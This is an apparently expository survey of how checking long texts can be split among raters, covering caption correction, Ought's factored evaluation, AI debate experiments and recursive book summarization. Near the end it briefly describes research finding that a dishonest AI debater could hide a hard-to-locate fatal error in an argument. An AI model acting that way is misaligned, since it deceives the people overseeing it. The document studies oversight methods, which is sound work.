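Nobody in the group experiment corrected the captions alone, so it doesn't show how much the second and third editors added. The groups removed a third of the errors, while people working alone in the confidence score study removed nearly half. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the recordings in the confidence score study were only three minutes long and started with fewer mistakes. But the figures give no reason to assume that three editors did better than one would have.

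Better software would have helped more than the editors did. On the same video, the uncorrected transcripts from Whisper and Speechmatics had error rates of 4.06% and 3.69%, while the most accurate of the 20 groups ended with an error rate of 5.2%. The editors might have improved the Whisper and Speechmatics transcripts too, but the experiment didn't test that.

It is also unclear how much readers would have gained. Kuhn and colleagues showed 25 deaf and hard of hearing people the same video with captions at four error rates. These readers found captions with error rates of about 2% and 5% easier to understand than those with about 10% or 15%. The researchers conclude that the groups' error rate of 6.2% is close to the range that readers rated well. This is plausible, but no reader rated captions that the groups had corrected.

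The editors understood less of the video than the people who only watched it. They answered an average of 4 quiz questions correctly, compared with 5.5 in the control group. They also rated their workload higher, at 44.4 on a 100-point scale against the control group's 13.4. Thirty-three of the 60 editors said they couldn't follow the content at all, and 22 commented that they had been listening and reading for errors instead of meaning.

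This could be a problem for shared checking more generally. Someone looking for wrong words may not notice that a speaker has contradicted something from two minutes earlier, even after hearing both statements. Letting every rater see a whole report may therefore not be enough to catch errors that span its parts, if each rater is looking for small faults.

### When correcting takes longer than typing

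Correcting a bad machine transcript can take longer than transcribing from scratch. *The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency* (Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which a machine draft saved time only if its word error rate was below 30%. Gaur (2015) had presented the first experiment at a student research competition. Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017) cite the 2016 paper's finding in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*.

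In the 2015 study, according to the website A11y Paradise, some of the 160 workers typed one-minute clips of talks from scratch, while others corrected drafts with error rates between 15% and 55%. The work took longest at an error rate of about 45%. When error rates were above 50%, 42.5% of workers deleted large parts of the draft and retyped them, which was faster than repairing them. Many workers with slightly better drafts apparently kept repairing text that would have been faster to retype.

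Medical secretaries had run into the problem more than a decade earlier. Mohr, Turner and colleagues (2003), in *Speech Recognition as a Transcription Aid*, randomly assigned doctors' dictated notes to be either typed as usual or produced by correcting a machine draft. Secretaries in the endocrinology division were 87.3% as productive with the drafts as without them. In psychiatry, the figures were 63.3% for transcriptionists and 55.8% for secretaries, according to Johnson, Lapkin and colleagues (2014) in *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care*.

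Current software usually has an error rate well below the 30% threshold. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech recognition systems. In March 2026 the lowest average error rate was 5.42% on short English clips and 7.32% on longer English recordings. For clear speech in a widely spoken language, correcting a draft should now be faster than typing.

The old finding may still apply where the software transcribes poorly. *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation* (2021) describes moderators in India who transcribed voice messages for a phone-based forum. Machine drafts saved them about 18% of their time, but they found drafts useful only up to an error rate of 10% to 15%, at most half the earlier threshold. Above that, they preferred to type the message themselves. To fix a word, they had to stop the audio, replace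 the word and restart the audio.

Even a helpful machine draft can leave a lot of work. Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025), in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, followed ten people correcting drafts in Bambara, a language of Mali that few people write fluently. An hour of speech took 30 hours to correct under observation and 36 hours at home. An earlier Bambara project without drafts took about 60 hours per hour of speech, though with different people and tools. Professionals typically transcribe an hour of English in three to six hours.

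Reports of time saved by machine transcription often leave out the time spent checking the transcripts. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) reports that Whisper transcribed nearly 13 hours of recordings in five hours, less than 1% of the estimated time by hand. That figure doesn't include checking.

People can also finish quickly because they overlook mistakes. A review of speech recognition in medicine, *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), reported that independent audits often found more errors than the software's users had noticed. A low error rate makes correction faster, but people may still miss the errors that remain.

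### Why words are easy to divide

People can judge most words with very little context. Visitors to websites with reCAPTCHA saw one word at a time and nearly matched professionals. The Bambara transcribers worked on clips that averaged 2.2 seconds and found clips longer than 15 seconds much harder. Some words need more context, such as "their" and "there", which sound the same. But the rest of the sentence is usually enough, so a rater rarely needs text from much earlier in the transcript.

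A word also has one right answer, the one the newspaper printed or the speaker said, which is why two visitors were so often enough. Researchers still need a few rules about what counts as the same answer. In the group experiment, for instance, the scoring treated the German contraction "gibt's" and its full form "gibt es" as identical. Punctuation is less clear-cut, since two careful people may put a comma in different places. The deaf and hard of hearing participants rated it almost as important as accurate words.

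It is also easy to show a rater the evidence for a single word. The website visitor sees a picture of the printed word, and the caption editor hears the speaker say it. But a resident can't judge the bus report's claim that ridership grew without seeing the passenger figures.

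## Arguments judged one step at a time

A rater can judge a claim without reading the whole text if someone puts the relevant evidence next to it. In 2019 the research group Ought ran what is still the most direct test of whether people can jointly judge something when each of them sees only part of it. Each participant saw one step of an argument about a text they hadn't read, and the researchers combined these judgements to decide whether the argument's conclusion was true. William Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the results in January 2020 in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

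The experiment tested factored cognition, the hypothesis that a group can solve a hard problem by combining many small contributions from people who don't know the whole problem. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates it with a person who has 15 minutes to answer a question but can hand up to 100 tasks to equally capable assistants, who could each have 100 assistants of their own.

### How the experiment worked

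For each trial, the researchers picked a Roger Ebert film review at random. Someone read the whole review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Ought calls this person an expert, though their only expertise was having read the review.

The expert then wrote an argument for the claim, whether the claim was true or false. The argument was a tree, with the main claim at the top, several subclaims supporting it, and quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations as rebuttals, meant to show that a claim had no support or that the first expert had taken a quotation out of context. The second expert could only quote the review and couldn't explain why a quotation mattered.

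Some judges saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true, from 0% to 100%. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and any rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. An argument with four subclaims therefore had five steps to judge. Neither group saw the review or the rest of the tree. Judges read at most about 600 characters of argument, while a review might be as long as 5,000.

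This makes the experiment different from debate, a proposal for scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge usually reads the whole exchange.

The researchers also made two simpler versions of each tree, one with only the main claim and one with quotations directly under the claim and no subclaims. They analysed 2,722 judgements on 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. Of these, 1,552 judgements were about the full two-level trees, which had 207 steps in total.

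### Merging the judges, then the steps

At least four people judged each step, and they often gave very different numbers. Ought merged their answers with a percentile and a threshold. A lower percentile gives the doubters more influence. Suppose five judges give a step 20%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The 50th percentile is the middle answer, 70%. The 25th percentile is 60%, and the 1st percentile is 21.6%, just above the lowest answer.

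A step passes if the chosen percentile is above the threshold. In the example, the five judges' answers pass the step at the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, but fail it at the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%.

The researchers then applied the weakest-link rule across the steps, so a single failed step led them to reject the main claim. This is harsh when one subclaim is weak but the others would have been enough to support the main claim.

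### How well the judges did

People who saw only the claims did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. Judges who did better with the trees must therefore have learned something from them.

The table shows each version at the settings that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. The two simpler versions include two more claims than the full trees, because some steps in the full trees for those two claims had too few judgements.

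| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| One step of a two-level tree | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

With the two-level trees, the judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims (a miss rate of 4%), but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones (a false alarm rate of 58%). Of the 11 claims they accepted, 10 were true. Overall, they were right about 34 of the 49 claims, compared with 25 for rejecting every claim unread.

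The false alarms would be a bigger problem in a report that is mostly accurate. Suppose 90 of its 100 claims are true and the judges make mistakes at the same rates. They would reject about 10 false claims and 52 or 53 true ones, so someone would have to recheck more than 60 claims to find the 10 false ones.

The results also don't show that splitting an argument into more steps helped. Judges were right about 34 of 49 claims with two-level trees and 33 of 51 with quotations alone. With quotations alone, the arguments were short and each judge saw the whole of one. Some judges of the two-level trees also had more text to go on, which should have given those trees an advantage.

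### Settings chosen after the fact

Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, so the best results would probably be worse on new trees. For example, the judges who saw bare claims had no evidence to judge them by, yet they had perfect precision at the chosen settings because they accepted only two claims and both happened to be true.

Other settings gave much worse results for the same two-level trees:

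| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

An accuracy of 0.55 means 27 of the 49 answers were right, two more than if every claim had been rejected. At the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the judges accepted 12 of the 24 true claims and 8 of the 25 false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

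If the researchers had kept the 25th percentile and lowered the threshold to 25%, their figures show that the rule would have rejected nine false claims and only one true one. A rejection would then have been strong evidence that a claim was false, but 16 of the 39 accepted claims would also have been false. An organiser could tune the rule to make either the acceptances or the rejections trustworthy, but no setting the researchers reported did both.

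The settings matter so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe what they read. Most steps, even those with false claims, had an average judgement above 50%. Some true claims convinced nearly everyone, but no false claim struck everyone as false. Averaging their judgements would therefore have let more false claims through.

The best setting avoids this by relying almost entirely on the most doubtful judge. An average two-level tree collected about 32 judgements, and one very low score was usually enough to reject it. This catches faults that only one person notices, but it also means that one careless or hard-to-please judge can get a sound argument rejected, which helps explain why the judges rejected more than half of the true claims.

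### When the answer was elsewhere in the review

To understand the mistakes, Ought examined each tree using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It lists twelve true claims that the judges rejected and nine false claims that they accepted, although its accuracy figures imply eight.

One of the false claims was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The first expert supported it with two quotations from Ebert's review, which called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and said the film was about "slumming brats". A judge who sees only those phrases could reasonably picture teenagers. Ebert meant immature people in their twenties. Various remarks in the review make this clear, including one that a character is a college graduate, but no short quotation brought them together.

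The researchers describe the general pattern with probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, then P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1. The claim looks more likely than not from the quotation alone, but very unlikely to someone who has read the full text. In some cases a 300-character rebuttal would have been enough, but the limit was 200. In others, the context that changed the meaning was scattered through the whole review.

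More judges would not have corrected this mistake, because none of them had the missing context. The second expert had it but could not pass it on. "They are adults, and one has finished college" would have fitted easily within the limit, but the expert could only use quotations.

Scattered evidence also led judges to reject true claims. For six of the twelve, the support in the review was ambiguous or indirect. One review describes how the heroine, Ruth, puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck blowing smoke in a traffic jam, and a stranger who spoils the ending of her book. No single sentence is much evidence of the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable, so an expert who wants to show that Ebert liked the film has no good line to quote.

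Raters who each see only an extract of an AI-written report would have the same difficulty judging its tone or balance. A report can give one side of a dispute four sympathetic pages and the other a single grudging paragraph without containing a sentence that a rater could mark as biased.

### When the evidence was missing

Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached a worldwide audience despite a ban in China. The expert supported it with four subclaims: the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban.

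These subclaims mention all the main claim's topics (politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement), but they don't include the point that the reviewer was excited about the *political statement* reaching the world. The reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked the gap and accepted the claim.

Unlike the judges of the activists claim, these judges could see everything they needed on one screen: the main claim and all four subclaims. A careful reader could have asked which subclaim supported the words "political statement". People overlooked the flaw because they had to notice that this support was missing and nothing on the screen pointed to the gap, not because dividing the argument had hidden it.

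Overlooking missing evidence was the most common kind of mistake. Ought found it in eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted. It also blamed overly complicated steps in eight of the nine, so the two problems usually occurred together. The second expert couldn't help here either, because no quoted passage can prove that a reviewer never said something. Similarly, the reCAPTCHA system couldn't recover a word that both programs had skipped, because it had nothing to show visitors.

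### Who did the reading

People who had read the whole review helped the untrained judges by choosing the claim, breaking it into steps, picking the quotations and looking for evidence against it. The judges only had to decide whether each step held up.

That preparation was a large part of the work. Two people read each review in full, and one of them wrote an argument about it. The judges then gave about 32 answers per tree. One person could have read a one-page review and judged the claim more quickly. The method could therefore save effort only if AI systems wrote the arguments and rebuttals or if the text were much longer, and the experiment tested neither condition.

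Ought found that experts' mistakes in preparing the material contributed to eight of the twelve cases in which judges wrongly rejected a true claim. For instance, some subclaims were more specific than they needed to be, which gave doubtful judges a reason to fail them.

The claims may also have been easier than those in a real report. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment and were told to choose claims that a two-level tree could support well. They also chose only claims they considered clearly true or clearly false. A report on a bus service would include many claims in between, such as that a new timetable "largely solved" overcrowding.

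The pool of participants was small, and many of them judged several steps of the same tree. The researchers tried to avoid this when scheduling people, and they threw out the answers of anyone who said that other steps had influenced them, though people don't always know what has influenced them.

### Later tests of the remedies

Ought proposed several changes:

- let the second expert explain a rebuttal instead of only quoting
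- make each step simpler, which would require larger trees
- have several people check each main claim before anyone builds a tree for it
- give judges clearer instructions and more practice with feedback

Ought had not tried any of them when it published the results, and it did not try them later. By its later account, it stopped these experiments at the end of 2019 and moved on to Elicit, then a tool for forecasters. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still lists factored evaluation, its name for dividing up the checking of an argument, among "yet unproven approaches". In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), a reader, Wei Dai, wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments.

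Other researchers have since tested some of these changes, but they did not divide an argument among judges and merge their verdicts on its steps. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with a passage, along with quotations and a written argument for each of two answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counter-arguments and compared judges who saw them with judges who saw only the passage and quotations. The arguments made no useful difference in either of these early experiments.

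A longer exchange worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Judges answered questions about short stories they hadn't read. Two people who had read the story argued for different answers, using explanations and short quotations, and the judge could question them for as many rounds as seemed worthwhile. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they talked to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

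Michael and colleagues used only questions that everyone given unlimited time had answered correctly, much like the quality control Ought wanted for its claims. They also kept to questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, the kind Ought's trees had failed on. A judge who suspected a phrase meant something else in context could ask about it. Judges also learned the right answer after every debate.

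However, each judge saw the whole debate, and the 19 participants were not typical recruits, since twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six were members of the research team. In 46% of the debates where the judge was wrong, the person defending the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. A method that relies on rebuttals depends on the skill of the people writing them, as Ought had found when its experts picked poor quotations.

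More recent work suggests untrained people can benefit too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers balanced the judges so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI adviser did not improve it.

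Carro and colleagues also merged the verdicts of several judges, which they say earlier debate experiments had not done. Every judge read the whole debate. With weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards, a gain of 19.5 percentage points. Individual judges gained 16.3 points, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting.

The evidence on simpler steps is less encouraging. Ought thought its judges disagreed partly because the task was unclear, and suggested starting with an easier task such as arithmetic. *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) happened to collect judgements of this kind. It asked crowd workers whether an AI system had correctly carried out single steps in solving school maths problems, such as adding or subtracting the right numbers. Three workers judged each of 1,975 steps, and all three agreed on only 973, just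 under half. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.41.

Some of that disagreement may not have been about arithmetic, because the workers also had to consider whether an answer had the right format. Sung and colleagues kept only the unanimous judgements and used them to train an automatic checker. One way they judged a whole solution was by the checker's lowest score on any step, which applies a weakest-link rule to a program's scores instead of people's verdicts.

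Breaking a claim down doesn't reliably help even when one person sees all the pieces. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people checked factual claims with advice from an AI system. One claim, about an international trade agreement, broke down into three smaller facts, each with its own supporting documents. People who went through the smaller facts did no better overall than people who judged the claim in one go, though they did better when the AI's advice was misleading. Asking them to think about how useful each document was made their results worse, perhaps because it gave them too much to keep in mind.

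*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that nobody knows how often the pieces of an AI safety research task are easier for people to judge than the whole. Even experts may disagree about some pieces, such as how much weight an experiment deserves.

Ought hoped eventually to check claims about whole collections of books using trees five levels deep, but larger arguments have more places to hide a mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater in debates about physics problems could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a different form of debate to reduce this problem, based on theory rather than tests with people. If people judge every step, as they did in Ought's work, nobody has to know in advance where the error is. But longer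 arguments then require more judgements, which increases the risk of a false alarm.

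## Book summaries supervised passage by passage

Ought hoped to extend its method to whole books. OpenAI tried a related idea on novels, training versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise them (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The people who supervised the training judged summaries of short passages without reading the books the passages came from.

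Books were too long for both the model and the human raters. In 2021, GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, and a person needed over 12 hours to read a typical book. Current models can take in a whole novel at once, but people still need just as long to read one.

### Summaries of summaries

Software cut the book into passages of about 450 words, at chapter or paragraph breaks where possible. The model summarised each passage in at most 100 words or so. The software then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarised the joined text as if it were another passage. This continued with larger groups until one summary was left. An average book's 200 or so passages became about 20 group summaries, then about three longer ones, and finally one.

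A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to summarise without knowing who "she" refers to. The model was therefore also given its summaries of the preceding passages, as many as would fit. At higher levels, it was given the preceding summaries from the same level. These provided some context from earlier in the book but none from later.

### Training without reading the book

OpenAI paid labellers to write and judge summaries. They first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Later they compared two of the model's summaries of the same text and chose the better one, and the researchers used these choices for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The labellers looked for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important points. They had some training, since OpenAI gave them detailed instructions and often had a second labeller comment on their work.

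Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had just summarised, which was a passage of the book at the lowest level and a group of the model's own earlier summaries at higher levels. Wu and colleagues would have liked to let labellers consult the book when those earlier summaries were confusing, but decided against it because GPT-3 could take only a small input and the change would have added complexity.

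A labeller took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. Reading and summarising a whole book took over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as a typical small task. Wu and colleagues estimate that labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books in the time needed for 100,000 small tasks.

But most of that saving came from leaving passages unchecked. At four minutes each, one comparison for every passage of an average book would take about 13 hours, as long as reading the book and writing a summary. Comparisons at the higher levels would add more time. The researchers could check only a sample because the model applied what it learned to passages nobody had judged. Models trained only to summarize the opening group of passages from each book and merge those summaries did about as well on whole books as models trained on every part.

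An organiser checking whether one particular report is sound can't rely on a sample in this way, because a fault may be in a passage nobody read. Dividing the report among many people would get it checked sooner, but it wouldn't reduce the total hours much.

### What readers of the whole book thought

To test the finished summaries, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated each other's summaries and the models' from 1 to 7. At 12 hours a book, the reading alone took nearly 1,000 hours.

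The books had to be new because a model may have learned about famous ones in training. When Wu and colleagues changed many of the names in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort's, the model still called him Voldemort. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) found that newer models often summarized a few classics, such as *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, better from memory than from the full text.

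In OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the best model's summaries scored 5 just over 15% of the time and 6, about the average score for human-written summaries, just over 5% of the time. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than people's. The two readers of a book agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of two model summaries was better, so the ratings were not just a matter of taste.

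Model size and training method both affected the quality of the summaries. The researchers tested models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The larger models did significantly better when they had also learned from comparisons than when they had only imitated human summaries. The smaller models improved less. Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect as written summaries.

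Readers complained that the model confused characters and missed the point of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Many summaries read like a list of events. Still, all six nonfiction books were among the 11 with the highest average ratings, which is weak evidence that factual reports are easier to summarise this way than novels.

Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than summaries at any single step. Someone who had seen only the step-by-step ratings would therefore have overestimated the finished summaries. Judgements of small parts were good enough to train the model, but only people who had read the whole book could tell how well the training had worked.

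### How mistakes move up

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance, but the passage alone doesn't, and the model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

A labeller at the next level would see the marriage proposal but not the passage it came from. Under the labelling rules, a group summary that repeated the proposal would count as accurate, and one that correctly mentioned a dance would count as wrong.

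A higher level also cannot restore a detail that a lower one dropped. A clue in a mystery may look trivial in the second chapter and become important only when the detective names the murderer. By then the clue is missing from the summaries, which are all that the model merging them sees. Even a fairly reliable summariser will lose many details this way. If each of four rounds of summarising keeps an important detail 80% of the time, the detail reaches the final summary only 41% of the time.

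The final summary can miss one of the book's main themes even if no step goes wrong. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds up through small details across a book. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so a labeller would be right to prefer one that leaves it out, and the theme never reaches the final summary.

Their summaries of the novel *In an Instant* show how badly the parts can fit together. According to the best human-written summary, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost, while her best friend Mo survives. In one of the model's summaries, Mo dies in the crash and later notices her mother standing alone at a wedding. Finn does not appear, so the model had probably given her part to Mo. The readers gave this summary a 2. A reader without the book could notice that a dead girl seems to be at a wedding, but would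 need the book to tell what had gone wrong.

Poor summaries at lower levels also made supervision harder at higher levels. Labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Wu and colleagues suggest this as one reason training on all the levels brought no improvement over training on the opening group.

Keeping all the intermediate summaries lets a person who doubts a statement trace it back to the original passage. An organiser could make the same check possible by having raters cite the relevant passage in their notes.

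In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) tested whether going back to the source during merging helps. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 model key sentences from the original text alongside the summaries it was merging. When they checked the results by hand for one novel, 72.7% of the claims in the final summary were correct with the added sentences, compared with 59.1% for ordinary merging.

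When the summaries were replaced entirely with original sentences, only 48.8% of the claims were correct. The resulting summaries tended to dwell on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. One novel is not enough to establish the exact sizes of these differences, but automatic scores on 194 books were also better when both summaries and source text were used. Someone merging raters' reports would probably need the source text as well as the reports.

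### Checking every claim in a summary

A summary can get a high overall rating and still contain errors. One model summary of the novel *Dear Edward* received a 6 overall and a 6 for accuracy. In that summary, Edward gets a letter from a man called Mark about the $7.3 million Mark has left him in his will. But according to the best human-written summary, Mark died in a plane crash that only Edward survived, and Mark's brother gave Edward the money.

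In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had people check book summaries one claim at a time. To avoid paying for the reading, they hired 14 people who had already read recently published novels for pleasure. Five AI models summarised 26 of these books, using the same method of summarising and merging, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. Readers marked each claim as faithful to the book, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence where they could.

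One reader took about 11 hours to check the five summaries of a book, or roughly five and a half minutes per claim, even though the reader already knew the story and could search its text. The reader received $200 for the work.

| Model | Most text summarised at once, in tokens (word fragments) | Claims rated faithful | Summaries criticised for omissions | Summaries criticised for chronology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
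| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 52.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 80.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 65.4% | 61.5% |

The books averaged about 121,000 tokens, so Claude 3 Opus could usually read a whole book at once. The two models that worked with long stretches of text made fewer mistakes about the order of events, as one would expect if merging confuses that order. But GPT-4 Turbo's summaries were no more faithful than those of GPT-4, which worked with pieces about one-fiftieth as long, so using fewer pieces was evidently not enough to make a summary accurate.

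Only five summaries had every claim marked faithful. A weakest-link rule would therefore have rejected nearly all the summaries, including many that readers praised. For summaries like these, an organiser would need to distinguish serious errors from small ones before merging the raters' judgements.

Half of the false claims that Kim and colleagues analysed required indirect reasoning to refute, and only 37% directly contradicted something in the book. One false claim was that a character's mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. The confrontation never happens, but someone who has read only one chapter can't know that. A group that divided the novel among its members could still refute the claim if every member reported that the scene was missing from their part. That would not work for a claim about a character's motives or the book's style. One reader said that an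 accurate citation for claims about style would be the whole book.

The researchers also tried using AI models to check 723 of the claims. They rated each model's ability to find false claims by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.386 when given the entire book but only 0.259 when given the passages that human readers had quoted as evidence. As in Ought's experiment, the selected quotations often didn't provide enough context. Claude 3 Opus did best, scoring 0.582 with the entire book, but was still too unreliable to replace the readers.

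Checking claims one at a time misses omissions, so Kim and colleagues also asked readers to comment on each summary as a whole. Between a third and two thirds of each model's summaries lacked key events. A group checking a summary in pieces would need at least one person who knows the whole source to comment on the whole summary. Scoring shorter summaries clause by clause costs less but also misses omissions.

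### Newer checks of book summaries

Researchers have since tried to reduce the work of checking. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, had readers of 67 recent novels write pairs of claims, one true and one false, that differed only slightly. *LongNovel* (2026) used the same kind of pairing to test AI checkers on summaries of texts up to about 100,000 tokens long. Two people validated 204 of the test summaries by comparing a faulty version with a sound one and the source text, and their agreement was high, at 0.902. The pairing must have made their job easier, but an organiser checking a new report has no sound version to compare it with.

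Preparing *LongNovel* also involved dividing books among people. For 29 Chinese novels, one person summarised each chapter-sized piece and two others revised the summary. These summaries served as the reference for the test.

The best AI checker, DeepSeek-v4-flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.83 on the longest texts. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty summaries a checker catches and the share of sound ones it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. Combining its votes with those of two other models gave 0.82, so voting didn't help. Newer models may do better.

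*LongNovel* also directly tests dividing a summary and applying the weakest-link rule, with AI models in place of people. Software cut each summary into very short fragments and matched each one with a stretch of the novel. A model then judged the fragments separately. On texts of about 64,000 tokens, this method lowered DeepSeek-v3's balanced accuracy from 0.68 to 0.51, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.2's rose slightly, from 0.81 to 0.83.

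The researchers attribute this to a less accurate checker's errors accumulating quickly over so many decisions. Similarly, dividing a summary among people who often misjudge single fragments could give a worse verdict than asking one of them about the whole.

### Summarising what a thousand people think

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the same kind of repeated merging for public debates. It builds on the Habermas Machine, an AI system that reads people's written opinions, drafts a statement they might all support, and revises it in response to their criticism. In tests with groups of up to five, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators.

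For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest 100 virtual tables of ten people. The system would look for common ground first at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. They have not tested this, but they see it partly as a way to supervise the AI, because it is hard to tell whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions includes any the system invented. Residents could instead inspect the statements at each level.

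Residents have an advantage over OpenAI's labellers because each knows at least one of the original opinions and can object if the table's statement misrepresents it. But a view spread thinly across the tables could still disappear, like a theme in a novel. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents want later buses, and one of them sits at each table. The people at every table might reasonably leave this out as one person's request, and the final statement would then omit a request made by a tenth of the residents.

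The Habermas Machine might prevent this, because in the small-group tests it gave minority views at least their proportionate weight. But those tests didn't involve merging one group's statement with another's. A simpler precaution would be for each table to pass on a list of the requests it left out, so that someone could count how often each came up.

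## Long summaries checked clause by clause

A short story takes far less reading than a novel, so several people can each read all of it and then judge a summary in small pieces. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, January 2023) compared this method with asking people to rate a whole summary at once. The summaries came from models older than ChatGPT, such as BART and LongT5, which made many mistakes.

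Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found no human evaluation of such summaries in 119 of them. The other 43 papers usually had raters give each summary one overall rating, and only 12 reported how closely the raters agreed.

### A score made of yes-or-no answers

To get smaller units, Krishna and colleagues cut each sentence at its conjunctions and punctuation marks. Most of the resulting units were clauses. For each one, an annotator (a person who labels text) answered yes or no to whether the source supported it. The summary's score is the average of those answers:

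F = (F<sub>1</sub> + F<sub>2</sub> + … + F<sub>n</sub>) / n

n is the number of clauses, and each F on the right is 1 if the source supports its clause and 0 if it doesn't. If the source supports 27 of a summary's 30 clauses, the summary scores 0.9, or 90 on a 100-point scale.

The researchers tested this on 120 summaries of a little over 200 words each. Some summarised science fiction stories of about 5,200 words, and others biomedical papers of about 3,100 words. Three people rated each summary as a whole, and three judged it clause by clause. The table shows the average standard deviation of their scores, which measures how far the three scores typically were from their average.

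| Source | Whole summary rated at once | Judged by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 points | 6.8 points |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 points | 7.3 points |
| Biomedical papers, with less copying from the source | 11.7 points | 9.3 points |

Scores of 55, 75 and 95 have a spread of roughly 18.5 points, while scores of 67, 75 and 83 have a spread of about 7. With scores this much closer together, a researcher needs fewer summaries to tell which of two models is better. On average, both methods ranked the models in the same order.

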